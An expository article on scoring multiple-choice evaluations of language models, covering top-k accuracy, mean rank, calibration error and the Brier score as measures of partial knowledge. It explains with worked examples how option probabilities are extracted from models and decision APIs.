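# Top-k Accuracy, Mean Rank, Calibration Error and the Brier Score as Measures of Partial Knowledge in Multiple-Choice Tests of AI Models

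## Multiple-choice tests and partial knowledge

A question in a multiple-choice test usually has a stem, which poses the problem, and a fixed list of alternatives, of which one is correct and the others are plausible wrong answers, called distractors (Ng and Chan, 2009). Educators have used the format for more than a hundred years. It is now also the dominant way of testing large language models, the AI systems that learn from text and produce it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) attributes this to the format's low cost and ease of use on a large scale.

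A multiple-choice test is usually scored by the share of questions the model answers correctly. Four other measures use more of the model's answer. Top-k accuracy and mean rank depend on where the model ranks the correct option. Expected calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it is right, and the Brier score measures the error in the probabilities it assigns to all the options. These measures matter most when a model has partial knowledge, meaning that it can favour the correct option over some of the distractors but cannot choose it reliably.

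### What top-1 accuracy counts and what it discards

An evaluator gives the model a question with its answer options and obtains a score for each option, usually a probability. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which that option is correct.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes how to score a decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option instead of generating text. If the correct option ties with others for the best score, it earns an equal share of the credit, so a two-way tie is worth half a point and the order of the options does not matter. Chance accuracy is the average across questions of one divided by the number of options, which is 25% when every question has four. Because a model can beat chance without reading the questions, the paper adds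 a baseline that always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data, and a control that pairs each question with the options of a different one. A model that uses the question should fall to chance on the control.

Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how a model ranks the options below first place or how large the first option's lead is. A correct option that ranks first with a probability of 0.97 and one that ranks first with 0.26 each earn one point. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, defined a person's knowledge of a question as how strongly the person believes in each possible answer. For a question with three options, they drew every such state as a point in a triangle. Under ordinary scoring, where a right answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, the best strategy is to answer every question with the option one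 believes most. This divides the triangle into three regions, one for each answer, so a student who is certain of an answer and a student who only slightly favors it respond identically. With a language model, the information about strength of belief is lost later, during scoring, and the loss is easier to avoid because the evaluator often has the probabilities but doesn't use them.

How much information is lost by scoring answers only as right or wrong depends on the test's length and purpose. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the option probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model in which the appeal of each option changes with the language model's ability. In one of their examples, a science question whose correct answer is the Sun, choosing Saturn is wrong but reflects some knowledge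 of the subject. Averaged over questions, knowing which distractor a model chose added 101% to the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer pins down ability, compared with knowing only whether the answer was right. That figure holds within their fitted model, which treats ability as a single quantity. They also estimated the ability of language models left out of the fitting. Ranking these models using only whether each answer was right gave a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking based on full information, where 1 means the same order. Using the wrong answers alone gave 0.94. Right-or-wrong scoring is therefore nearly enough for ranking models over a very large bank of questions. The lost information matters more when the test is short, or when one wants to know what a model knows about a particular question.

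### Four states of a test-taker on one question

If knowledge of a question is a spread of belief over its options, we can distinguish four states. When A is the correct option and the probabilities are listed in the order A, B, C, D, full knowledge looks something like 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01. No knowledge is 0.25 on each, and the test-taker can only guess. A firm false belief might be 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02. Partial knowledge includes many distributions between these, such as 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, where the test-taker has ruled out two distractors but cannot decide between the remaining options, and 0.40, 0.50, 0.05, 0.05, where the test-taker slightly favors one wrong option over the correct one. Otoyo and Bush illustrate partial knowledge with a chess problem in *Addressing the shortcomings of traditional multiple-choice tests*. A novice may see that one of four proposed moves is illegal but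 have no way to choose among the other three, while a somewhat better player can rule out two.

The borders between the states are conventional, since the probabilities vary continuously, but right-or-wrong marking does not separate even the clear cases. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) point out in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* that a person with partial knowledge looks like someone who knows nothing after a wrong answer and like someone with perfect information after a right one. Lee and Matsuo (2017) similarly criticise surveys that count correct answers to political questions in *Decomposing political Knowledge*. The count cannot distinguish the misinformed, who hold a wrong belief strongly, from the uninformed, who guessed.

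Test-takers with very different knowledge can all score 4 out of 10 on four-option questions. One may know two answers and guess blindly on the other eight, getting two more right on average. Another may narrow eight questions down to two options each and guess, getting four right on average, and hold firm false beliefs about the remaining two. A third may know four answers and be firmly wrong about the other six. Top-1 accuracy is 40% for all three, even though relying on their advice would have very different results.

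A firm false belief is worse than ignorance, both on a test and outside it. In *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, Frary (1980) analysed six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions and showed that misinformation always leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. For example, on a four-option question with ordinary marking, a blind guesser scores a quarter of a point on average, while a misinformed test-taker scores nothing.

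The state is also fairly common among human test-takers. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (Leclercq and Poumay, 2004) describes a vocabulary test in which 3,905 students entering Belgian universities rated their certainty in each of 45 answers from 0% to 100%. About 33% of the answers were correct and given with more than 50% certainty. Another 20% were wrong and given with more than 50% certainty, which Leclercq and Poumay call "dangerous knowledge", and 4% of all answers were wrong and given with full certainty.

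### How educational testing came to measure partial knowledge

Designers of tests for human students tried to recover the lost information by changing how students answer. Otoyo and Bush trace one such format to Dressel and Schmid in 1953, in which students may select several options when unsure which is correct. Coombs, Milholland and Womer published an article on assessing partial knowledge in 1956. Bradhard's *Use of the coombs elimination procedure in classroom tests* describes the procedure named after Coombs, in which students mark the incorrect options rather than the correct one.

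Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, give the traditional scoring for this method. On a question with n options, a student gains 1/(n−1) points for each distractor eliminated and loses 1 point for eliminating the correct option. With four options, a student who eliminates all three distractors scores 1, one who eliminates only two distractors scores 2/3, and one who leaves the question blank scores 0. A student who firmly believes in one distractor eliminates the other two and the correct option, and so scores 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Each of the four states therefore gets a different score. Vanderoost and colleagues ran elimination tests, with a modified scoring rule, as real exams for medical students in Leuven. At each sitting, between 95.5% and 98.4% of the students expressed doubt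 between two or more options at least once, and on average they did so on roughly one question in six.

Elimination shows which options a student has ruled out, but not which of the remaining options the student prefers. In 1965, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed asking students to give a probability for every option. "Partial knowledge exists", he wrote, and detecting it "is necessary and feasible" (quoted in Leclercq and Poumay). In an example from Poizner and colleagues, a student asked which of puppy, snail, scratch, grindstone and duck is closest in meaning to "whelp" might put 0.60 on puppy, 0.40 on duck and nothing on the rest. De Finetti also considered a simpler version in which students only rank the options and the score depends on the rank of the correct one, which is also the idea behind mean rank.

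When students are asked for probabilities and the score rises in proportion to the probability on the correct option, they do best by putting 1.0 on the option they think most likely. Their answer sheet then holds no more information than one from an ordinary test. In 1966 Shuford, Albert and Massengill gave a general treatment of scoring systems that reward honest probabilities, now known as proper scoring rules. The logarithmic version that Poizner and colleagues used gives 1 point for a probability of 1 on the correct option, 0.70 for 0.5 and 0.40 for 0.25.

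To test whether the additional effort was worthwhile, Poizner and colleagues controlled what their participants knew. They wrote five-option questions on obscure subjects such as the Kentucky rifle and handed out fact sheets that allowed a reader to eliminate exactly one, two, three or four of the options. Three groups of 169 students then answered by single choice, by ranking or by probabilities, and the experimenters checked how closely the scores followed the students' knowledge. They calculated that a single-choice test would have to be 1.52 times as long to be as reliable as the ranking test, and 1.63 times as long to match the probability test. People's knowledge is not usually so clear-cut. A follow-up with ordinary vocabulary questions had results in the same direction, but only 63 participants.

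*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven testing methods on tests in four subject areas, using six criteria. No method was uniformly superior, and how well each one did depended on the subject. Examinees took advantage of the new methods' special features to a surprising degree. On average, abler examinees were also better at judging how much they knew, so they had more to gain from these methods. This suggests that scores depend partly on what examinees know about the subject and partly on how well they can judge and report it, which is a problem if a test is meant to measure only knowledge.

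Such tests are easier to run with language models because nobody has to teach them the rules of a new answer sheet, but the results still mix knowledge and reporting. Fei and colleagues note that two language models may put the options in the same order and still differ greatly in sharpness, meaning how strongly they concentrate probability on a few options. This difference may come from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, rather than from knowledge. Their statistical model therefore gives each language model its own sharpness setting, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the order of the options.

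### Three invented models

This example is small enough to compute every measure by hand. Three invented models, N, C and S, answer the same ten four-option questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model uses the same four probabilities on every question and changes only which option gets each one.

| | Model N | Model C | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first choice | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
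| Probability of second choice | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Probability of third choice | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Probability of fourth choice | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Questions with the correct option first | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions with the correct option second | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Questions with the correct option third | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Questions with the correct option fourth | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three models have a top-1 accuracy of 40%. Ten questions would be far too few for a real test, since someone guessing blindly would get four or more right about 22% of the time, so the counts in the table are best read as the proportions each model would show on a very long test.

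Model N shows partial knowledge most clearly. Whenever it is wrong, the correct option ranks second with a probability of 0.40, not far below the top-ranked distractor. Model S ranks one option first on each question and gives the other three almost equal probabilities. On its six errors, the correct option ranks second, third and fourth twice each, as would be expected if those three options were ordered at random.

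Model C differs from model N only in sharpness. Its probabilities are N's raised to the 15th power and rescaled to add up to 1. This keeps the options in the same order but increases the ratio of the first probability to the second from 1.25 to about 28. After rounding, C gives 0.97 to its first choice, 0.03 to its second and 0 to the other two. On the six questions that C gets wrong, its ordering is the same as N's and would look like partial knowledge, but it gives 0.97 to a distractor, as it would if it held a firm false belief.

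## How a model's score for each option is obtained

The probabilities for the three invented models were given. With a real language model, the evaluator has to choose how to get an ordering of the options or a probability for each. The six common methods yield different amounts of information, and the same model can score differently depending on which one the evaluator uses.

| Method | What the evaluator gets | Top-k accuracy and mean rank | Calibration error | Brier score |
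|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | A probability for each option | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likelihood of the option's text | A score for each option | Yes | After conversion to probabilities | After conversion to probabilities |
| Probabilities the model writes out | Numbers in a text | Yes, with ties | Yes | Yes, if every option has a number |
| Repeated samples | Each option's share of the answers | Approximately | Approximately | Approximately |
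| Ranked list | An order | Yes | No | No |
| Decision model | Usually a probability for each option | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The probabilities of the letters

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To use these probabilities, the evaluator prints the question with its options labelled A to D, ends the prompt where the answer should begin, and reads off the probabilities of the four letters. They usually add up to less than 1, because the model also gives some probability to other continuations, such as "The" or a line break. The evaluator ignores these and divides each letter's probability by the sum for all four, a step known as renormalisation:

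P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

Suppose A is correct and model N's next-token probabilities are 0.32 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.04 each for C and D, with the other 0.20 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, which are N's probabilities on the questions it gets wrong. The order of the options stays the same, and all four measures can use the result.

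Renormalisation hides how much probability the model originally gave the letters. If N's raw values were a hundred times smaller, the result would be identical, even though N would start its reply with something other than a letter more than 99% of the time. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*AnyJev Technical Report*, 2026) call the sum of the letters' raw probabilities the "answer mass" and report it before any accuracy figure. Their prompt for the open model gpt-oss left out a formatting marker that has to precede the answer. The answers still looked plausible, but an answer mass of 0.000 exposed the fault. On a yes/no task, the mass was only 0.408 for one small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and they excluded that result.

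Larger models usually place more of their probability on the valid labels. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) compared the commercial decision model Jev with two open models on 37 datasets. The open models placed medians of 0.997 and 1.000 of their probability on the valid labels, so renormalising discarded very little.

The labels can cause problems. In an early version of their test, Deußer and colleagues used numbers, and the label "36" coincided with the answer to a question about the element with atomic number 36. They switched to letters, using two-letter codes for questions with more than 26 options. Models also favour some letters and positions regardless of the question, which a later section covers.

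Even small differences in how a model's answer is read can affect accuracy. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) labelled the options with bracketed numbers and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each label. They compared this method with SemIf, an existing program that reads the probabilities of option letters. Using the same unmodified model, Qwen3.5-4B, their method averaged 78.6% across a set of public benchmarks and SemIf averaged 75.4%. The 3.2-point difference must therefore come from the prompt and the scoring.

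### The likelihood of the option's text

The evaluator can also score the words of the option instead of its label. If an option consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ and follows the question q, the model's probability of writing it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Evaluators usually add logarithms instead, which gives the same order:

log P(option | q) = log p(x₁ | q) + log p(x₂ | q, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

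Each additional token can only lower this sum, so long options are at a disadvantage. Length normalisation divides the sum by n to get an average per token. Some evaluators convert this average to perplexity, the exponential of its negative, and select the option with the lowest perplexity.

The two versions can disagree. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.50. Without length normalisation, the longer option scores the product of its probabilities, 0.05, and the short one wins. With it, the longer option scores the cube root of 0.05, about 0.37, and wins. Neither version is right in general. The sum penalises length, while the average favours options with predictable endings, such as "the Declaration of Independence", where the last word is almost certain given the words before it. Under both,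 a correct option can lose because its wording is unusual.

Either version ranks the options, which is enough for top-k accuracy and mean rank. For calibration error and the Brier score, the evaluator has to rescale the scores so that they add up to 1. In the example, the short option then gets 0.67 without length normalisation and 0.21 with it. The 0.67 is the probability that the model writes the short option, given that it writes one of the two. The 0.21 is not the probability of any event, so a calibration error based on it depends partly on how the evaluator converted the scores.

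Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared likelihood with prompting on 95 open models (0.1 to 104 billion parameters), using 88,910 questions from ten datasets. For the likelihood test, they had another model turn each option into a declarative sentence, so a four-option question became four statements. They gave the tested model each statement separately and counted the one with the lowest perplexity as its answer. For the prompting test, they gave the model the question and all the options, and it wrote its choice.

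Small models were often much more accurate on the likelihood test than when prompted. As model size increased, prompted accuracy rose steeply, while likelihood accuracy rose slowly and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had little effect on likelihood accuracy, but prompted accuracy overtook likelihood accuracy at a smaller model size in tuned models.

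The slow growth in accuracy with model size seems to come from judging each statement in isolation, where the model cannot compare the alternatives, rather than from likelihood scoring itself. Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control on 51 models, in which they scored the options by likelihood in the original multiple-choice context, and accuracy grew with size much as it did under prompting. A smaller comparison by Li and Wagle is consistent with this. On JevBench, a benchmark with 231 public decision questions, a program that scored each option separately reached 76.2%, against 81.4% for their joint method on the same model.

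Isolated scoring is also unreliable for judging second choices. With few exceptions, the models that Bondielli and colleagues tested showed almost no difference in perplexity between their first- and second-ranked statements. When the gap is that small, a slight rewording could reverse the order, so a correct option in second place is only weak evidence of partial knowledge.

### Probabilities, samples and rankings in text

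An evaluator who can only get text from a model can ask it to write down a probability for every option, as de Finetti proposed for students. If the numbers don't add up to 1, the evaluator rescales them. Round numbers such as 5% and 10% produce many ties in the ordering. If the model gives every option a number, the evaluator can compute all four measures. If it gives only its confidence in its chosen answer, the evaluator can compute the calibration error and the top-label Brier score, a version of the Brier score that ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. A written probability is generated text and may not match how often the model would choose that option.

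An evaluator can also ask the same question many times and use each option's share of the answers as its score. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, must be above zero, because at zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The shares therefore depend on the temperature the evaluator chooses as well as on the model.

Frequencies from repeated sampling are also noisy. Suppose that model N, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, answers one question ten times. The second option gets more answers than the first about 30% of the time, and the two tie about 13% of the time. About 35% of the time, neither of the last two options gets any answers, so the evaluator cannot order them. Noise also worsens the expected multiclass Brier score, raising it by the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the options, where p is an option's probability and n is the number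 of samples. For N, the increase is 0.0585 with ten samples and about 0.006 with a hundred, on a scale from 0 to 2.

The evaluator can also ask the model to rank the options. A complete ranking gives mean rank and top-k accuracy for every k. If the model names only a first and a second choice, the evaluator can compute top-2 accuracy and second-choice accuracy on errors, which is the share of wrong answers where the second choice is correct. But if the correct option on a four-option question is neither of the two choices, its rank is unknown, so the evaluator can't compute the mean rank.

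A ranking contains no probabilities, so an evaluator cannot compute a calibration error or a Brier score from it alone. Models N and C, which differ only in sharpness, would produce the same rankings. An evaluator could assign probabilities to the ranks, say 0.6 to every first place and 0.2 to every second, but the resulting score would measure the quality of the evaluator's probabilities, not the model's.

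### Finding the answer in a longer reply

All the text methods need a program that finds the answer in the model's reply. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested how well such programs agree with human readers. They gave multiple-choice questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts asked for a fixed answer format, gave examples, left the format open or asked for reasoning first. Four people read 1,000 of the replies and noted which option the model had chosen in each.

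The researchers compared these readings with three automatic methods: the letter probabilities at the start of the reply, search patterns such as "The answer is", and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. When the prompt demanded a fixed format, letter probabilities scored 94.1, search patterns 97.9 and the larger version of xFinder 98.4. When the format was open, the scores fell to 74.7 for letter probabilities, 90.7 for search patterns and 95.8 for xFinder. In one example from the paper, the model discusses deserts before choosing C, the correct answer, but A had the highest probability at the start of the reply.

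The extraction method can change the conclusion of an experiment. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 exam questions, when search patterns were used to extract the answers, the models averaged 57.6% accuracy when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they answered in a fixed format, so reasoning appeared not to help. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%, an advantage of 2.3 points for reasoning. The search patterns had found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning.

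xFinder is not a neutral reader either, and its agreement with people dropped to 89.7 on replies with reasoning. Some replies are hard for anyone to score. A model may argue for C and then write "Answer: A", or write "C. bank" when "bank" is option B. The evaluator needs a rule for such cases before computing anything, and particularly before computing ranks, where one misread letter can turn a first choice into a second.

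### When the model reasons before it answers

Reading the letter probabilities at the end of a reasoned reply avoids the extraction problem, but by then the model has usually written down its conclusion. After a text that ends with "so it must be B", the letter B has a probability close to 1, however uncertain the model was at the start. This probability measures how likely the model is to repeat its conclusion, and the order of the other letters is weak evidence of which option it would have picked instead.

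Li and Wagle let Qwen3.5-4B reason for a limited number of tokens, then added the words "Best answer" and an opening bracket and read the probabilities of the option numbers. Accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4% without reasoning to 94.8% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The option with the highest probability was consistently the one that the reasoning had reached, so the readout reliably finds the model's answer. It doesn't affect top-1 accuracy, but it adversely affects the other measures.

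The missing uncertainty lies in the differences between one run of reasoning and the next:

P(A | question) = the average, over the reasoning texts the model might write, of P(A | question, reasoning)

Suppose that model N reasons before answering, and that its reasoning leads to B in 50% of runs, to A in 40%, and to C and D in 5% each. At the end of each run, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the letter it reached. The probabilities from a single run would resemble model C's, but averaging them over many runs would roughly recover N's original probabilities.

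Repeated sampling is a natural method for models that reason, although every sample requires a full reply. The evaluator can also ask the model to write its probabilities at the end of a reply. Switching the reasoning off, as Deußer and colleagues did for their open models, gives a usable distribution from a single pass, but that distribution reflects the model's performance without reasoning, which may be considerably worse.

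### Decision models

TypeSafe AI started the current wave of decision models with Jev, released in September 2026. Each request to Jev contains a text or structured data and one or more questions about it. According to Deußer and colleagues, Jev accepts up to 255 options for a multiple-choice question and returns the selected option, a probability for every option and a separate confidence value. All four measures can use these probabilities.

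Jev's documentation defines the confidence value as (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the probability of the model's first choice. The value is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. Model N's first choice has a probability of 0.50, but its confidence value would be 0.33. An evaluator who used the confidence value instead of the probability to compute calibration error would make N look less confident than it is.

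Liquid AI followed with d1. According to PyTorchKR's Korean developer forum post *Liquid AI, 문장 생성 대신 Jev 호환 API로 분류 / 라우팅 / 점수를 처리하는* (2026), d1 returns the probabilities of preset options in a single call and uses the same question types as Jev, so developers can switch by changing the key, the address and the model name. Liquid AI first offered d1 only as an online service. It has since published a downloadable version with 2 billion parameters, *d1-2B*, and on November 16 it released updated online models, *d1.2* (2026).

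OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, instead runs on a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 智东西, adds that OpenAI changed how Luna runs instead of training a dedicated model, and that this cut some response times from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds.

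The news release *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three types of answer: a "predicate" estimates the probability that a condition is true, a "choice" selects one of the listed options, and a "score" rates the input on a rubric. The selected option alone is enough only for top-1 accuracy, and the other measures require a probability for each option. An evaluator could ask a separate predicate question about every option, but the probabilities may not add up to 1, and there is again the problem of judging each option in isolation.

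Outsiders don't know how Jev computes its probabilities, because its design and training are secret. But an ordinary language model can work as a decision model. Li and Wagle got the same JevBench accuracy, 81.4%, from Qwen3.5-4B's label probabilities as from its written answers, without further training. Fully retraining the model for decisions lowered accuracy slightly, to 80.1%, while a lighter form of training raised it to 84.0%. Many open decision models are ordinary language models with a program that reads their label probabilities, so they have that method's strengths and weaknesses.

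### What interfaces leave out

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token, but an evaluator using an online service gets only what the provider returns. For text-generating models, Deußer and colleagues describe the probability of an answer as "usually unavailable or unreliable". Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an open specification for such services, includes an optional setting that returns the most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities. Whether this setting works, and for how many tokens, depends on the provider and model, so evaluators have to check before planning a test around it.

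A service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens may leave out some of the answer letters, because words such as "The" and variants of the same letter, such as "B" with a space before it, can take up many of the places. If C and D are missing and the last token on the list has a probability of 0.001, each has a probability of at most 0.001, but the evaluator can't tell which of the two ranks higher.

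Replacing 0.001 with zero has little effect on the Brier score. It changes the squared error for that option by about 0.002 if the option is correct and by much less if it is wrong. Mean rank is affected more, because the correct option could be third or fourth, and the evaluator has to count its rank as 3.5 or make some other assumption. On a question with a hundred options, at least 80 would have no probability.

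Rounding has a similar effect. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 both become 0.00 at two decimal places, which creates a tie between options the model scored differently. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) demonstrated the Decisions API by asking whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, and got a probability of 0.0. That is a good answer to a single question, but if several options in a list come back as 0.0, their order is lost.

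## Top-k accuracy and mean rank

The correct option's rank is its position when an evaluator orders a question's options by score, from 1 if it comes first to K if it comes last of K options. Top-k accuracy and mean rank both summarise these ranks over a whole test.

### Definitions and chance levels

Top-k accuracy, A(k), is the share of questions on which the correct option is among the model's k highest-scored options. A(1) is ordinary accuracy, A(2) also counts the questions where the correct option comes second, and A(K), where K is the number of options, is always 1. Mean rank is the average rank of the correct option, so lower is better.

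The two measures are closely linked. Suppose the correct option ranks third of four. It falls outside the top 1 and the top 2 but inside the top 3, so it misses two cut-offs, and its rank is 1 plus 2. In general, an option at rank r misses the cut-offs from 1 to r − 1, so its rank is 1 plus the number of misses. Over a whole test, the share of questions that miss cut-off k is 1 − A(k). Averaging the ranks therefore gives:

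mean rank = 1 + [1 − A(1)] + [1 − A(2)] + … + [1 − A(K − 1)]

The top-k accuracies for all k determine the mean rank, which depends only on their sum. With more than two options, many different sets of accuracies have the same sum, so they cannot be recovered from the mean rank.

If a model orders K options at random, the correct one is equally likely to land in each place, so the expected top-k accuracy is k/K and the expected mean rank is (K + 1)/2. With four options, chance accuracy is 25% for top-1, 50% for top-2 and 75% for top-3, and the mean rank is 2.5. With ten options, chance accuracy for top-2 falls to 20%, and the mean rank rises to 5.5.

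When questions differ in their number of options, the evaluator averages the chance levels over the questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* uses a test set of 3,842 questions, of which 20 have three options and the rest have four. Chance is therefore 25.04% for top-1 accuracy and 50.09% for top-2, rather than 25% and 50%. The correction matters more for a collection like that of Fei and colleagues, whose questions have between 2 and 10 options. A rank of 2 is the worst possible result on a two-option question and nearly the best on a ten-option one.

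A rescaled rank solves this problem. If the correct option is at rank r among K options, the model ranks K − r of the K − 1 distractors below it, a share of (K − r)/(K − 1). This share is 1 when the correct option comes first, 0 when it comes last, and 0.5 on average for random orderings, whatever the number of options. It is also the probability that the correct option outranks a distractor picked at random, a pairwise comparison used in a study of hidden knowledge discussed later.

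The rule of sharing credit between tied options also applies to ranks. If the correct option ties with one distractor for second and third place, its rank is the average, 2.5, and it counts as half a point toward top-2 accuracy and a full point toward top-3 accuracy. The formula linking top-k accuracy and mean rank still holds.

### The three invented models

Model N's mean rank is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2)/10 = 1.6, and model S's is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 4)/10 = 2.2. Calculating S's mean rank from its top-k accuracies also gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.2.

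| | Chance | Model N | Model C | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top-2 accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean rank | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Share of distractors ranked below the correct option | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second-choice accuracy on errors | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

### Why top-2 accuracy alone misleads

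Model S beats chance in every row except the last. Its top-2 accuracy is 0.60, against 0.50 for random orderings, but all of this advantage comes from its first choices, which top-2 accuracy counts again. Its second choices reflect no knowledge, which a reader couldn't tell from top-2 accuracy alone.

To see how much a model gets in this way, suppose that its top-1 accuracy is a and that its errors carry no information, so the correct option is equally likely to be in any of the K − 1 places below the first. The second choice is then correct on 1/(K − 1) of the errors, which gives:

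A(2) = a + (1 − a)/(K − 1)

For S this is 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, which is exactly its score. A more accurate model gets a higher top-2 accuracy even if its second choices are no better. With four options, a model with 60% top-1 accuracy and random second choices reaches 73% top-2 accuracy. A model with 40% top-1 accuracy that ranks the correct option second on half of its errors reaches only 70%, even though its second choices are much more informative.

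Second-choice accuracy on errors removes the questions that the model already got right:

second-choice accuracy on errors = [A(2) − A(1)] / [1 − A(1)]

Its chance level is 1/(K − 1), or one third with four options. N ranks the correct option second on all six of its errors and S on two of six, so the measure is 1 for N and one third for S. Readers can compute it from any published report that gives both top-1 and top-2 accuracy.

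Correct first choices also improve mean rank. If errors carry no information, the average rank on them is (K + 2)/2, which is 3 with four options, so S's mean rank is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. To measure what a model's ranking shows beyond its first choices, an evaluator can compare two scores that are both 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect model. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, uses the first, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1/(K − 1) for a wrong one. It averages 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 0.2 for all three invented models. The second score is twice the share of distractors ranked below the correct option, minus 1, which is 0.6 for N and 0.2 for S. The two scores are equal when errors carry no information, so N's difference of 0.4 comes entirely from where it ranks the correct option when it is wrong.

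Second-choice accuracy is computed only on the questions a model gets wrong, so the sample is small for a good model. With 15 errors and a true second-choice accuracy of one third, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. Comparing two models is also difficult because they get different questions wrong. The stronger model's errors tend to be on harder questions, where a good second choice is harder too, so a fair comparison would use only the questions that both models got wrong.

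The chance level of 1/(K − 1) also assumes that a model without knowledge ranks the options at random. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench*, each question has six options, and the sample questions all end with "I don't know" and "None of the above". Suppose a model knows nothing about the subject but always ranks those two last and guesses among the other four, one of which is correct. Its mean rank is 2.5 instead of 3.5, and when its first choice is wrong, its second is right a third of the time instead of a fifth. The dataset includes the scores of all the options for 25 older models on 49,931 questions, but the published results grade only the first choice. Anyone could compute the rank measures from these scores, preferably with a better baseline than one fifth.

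*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* includes a control with mismatched options and a baseline that ignores the question. The control's top-1 accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 26.7% over 44 runs, close to chance, while the baseline reached 28.1%. An evaluator could compute mean rank and second-choice accuracy under both and use the results in place of the theoretical chance levels.

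### An endocrinology exam

Published tests rarely report second choices. *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination* (Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It uses 120 questions written for specialists preparing for board certification to compare three general models, which could search the web, with Mirror, a system that relies on a curated collection of medical guidelines and research. January AI built Mirror, and all six authors work for the company or advise it.

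The last column below is calculated from the top-1 and top-2 accuracies. Mirror's figure is exact. Mirror got 105 of the 120 questions right with its first choice and 111 within its first two, so the correct option was second on 6 of its 15 errors. The other figures are approximate because the percentages reported for those models don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 120.

| System | Top-1 accuracy | Top-2 accuracy | Second-choice accuracy on errors |
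|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 87.5% | 92.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.6% | 85.25% | about 42% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 81.1% | about 27% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 69.8% | 83.59% | about 46% |

Hosseinian and colleagues cite Mirror's 7.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 in top-2 accuracy to argue that general models are less useful to doctors who want to narrow down the possibilities, because they more often leave the correct answer out of their top two. General models do leave it out more often, but this is because their first choice is wrong more often. When Mirror's first choice is wrong, its second choice is no better than that of GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro.

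Mirror's lead over GPT-5.2 in top-2 accuracy is about what one would expect from first choices alone. If two systems have the same second-choice accuracy q, the gap between their top-2 accuracies is (1 − q) times the gap between their top-1 accuracies. Mirror leads by 12.9 points in top-1 accuracy, so with q at 0.40, its top-2 lead should be 7.7 points. The observed lead is 7.25 points.

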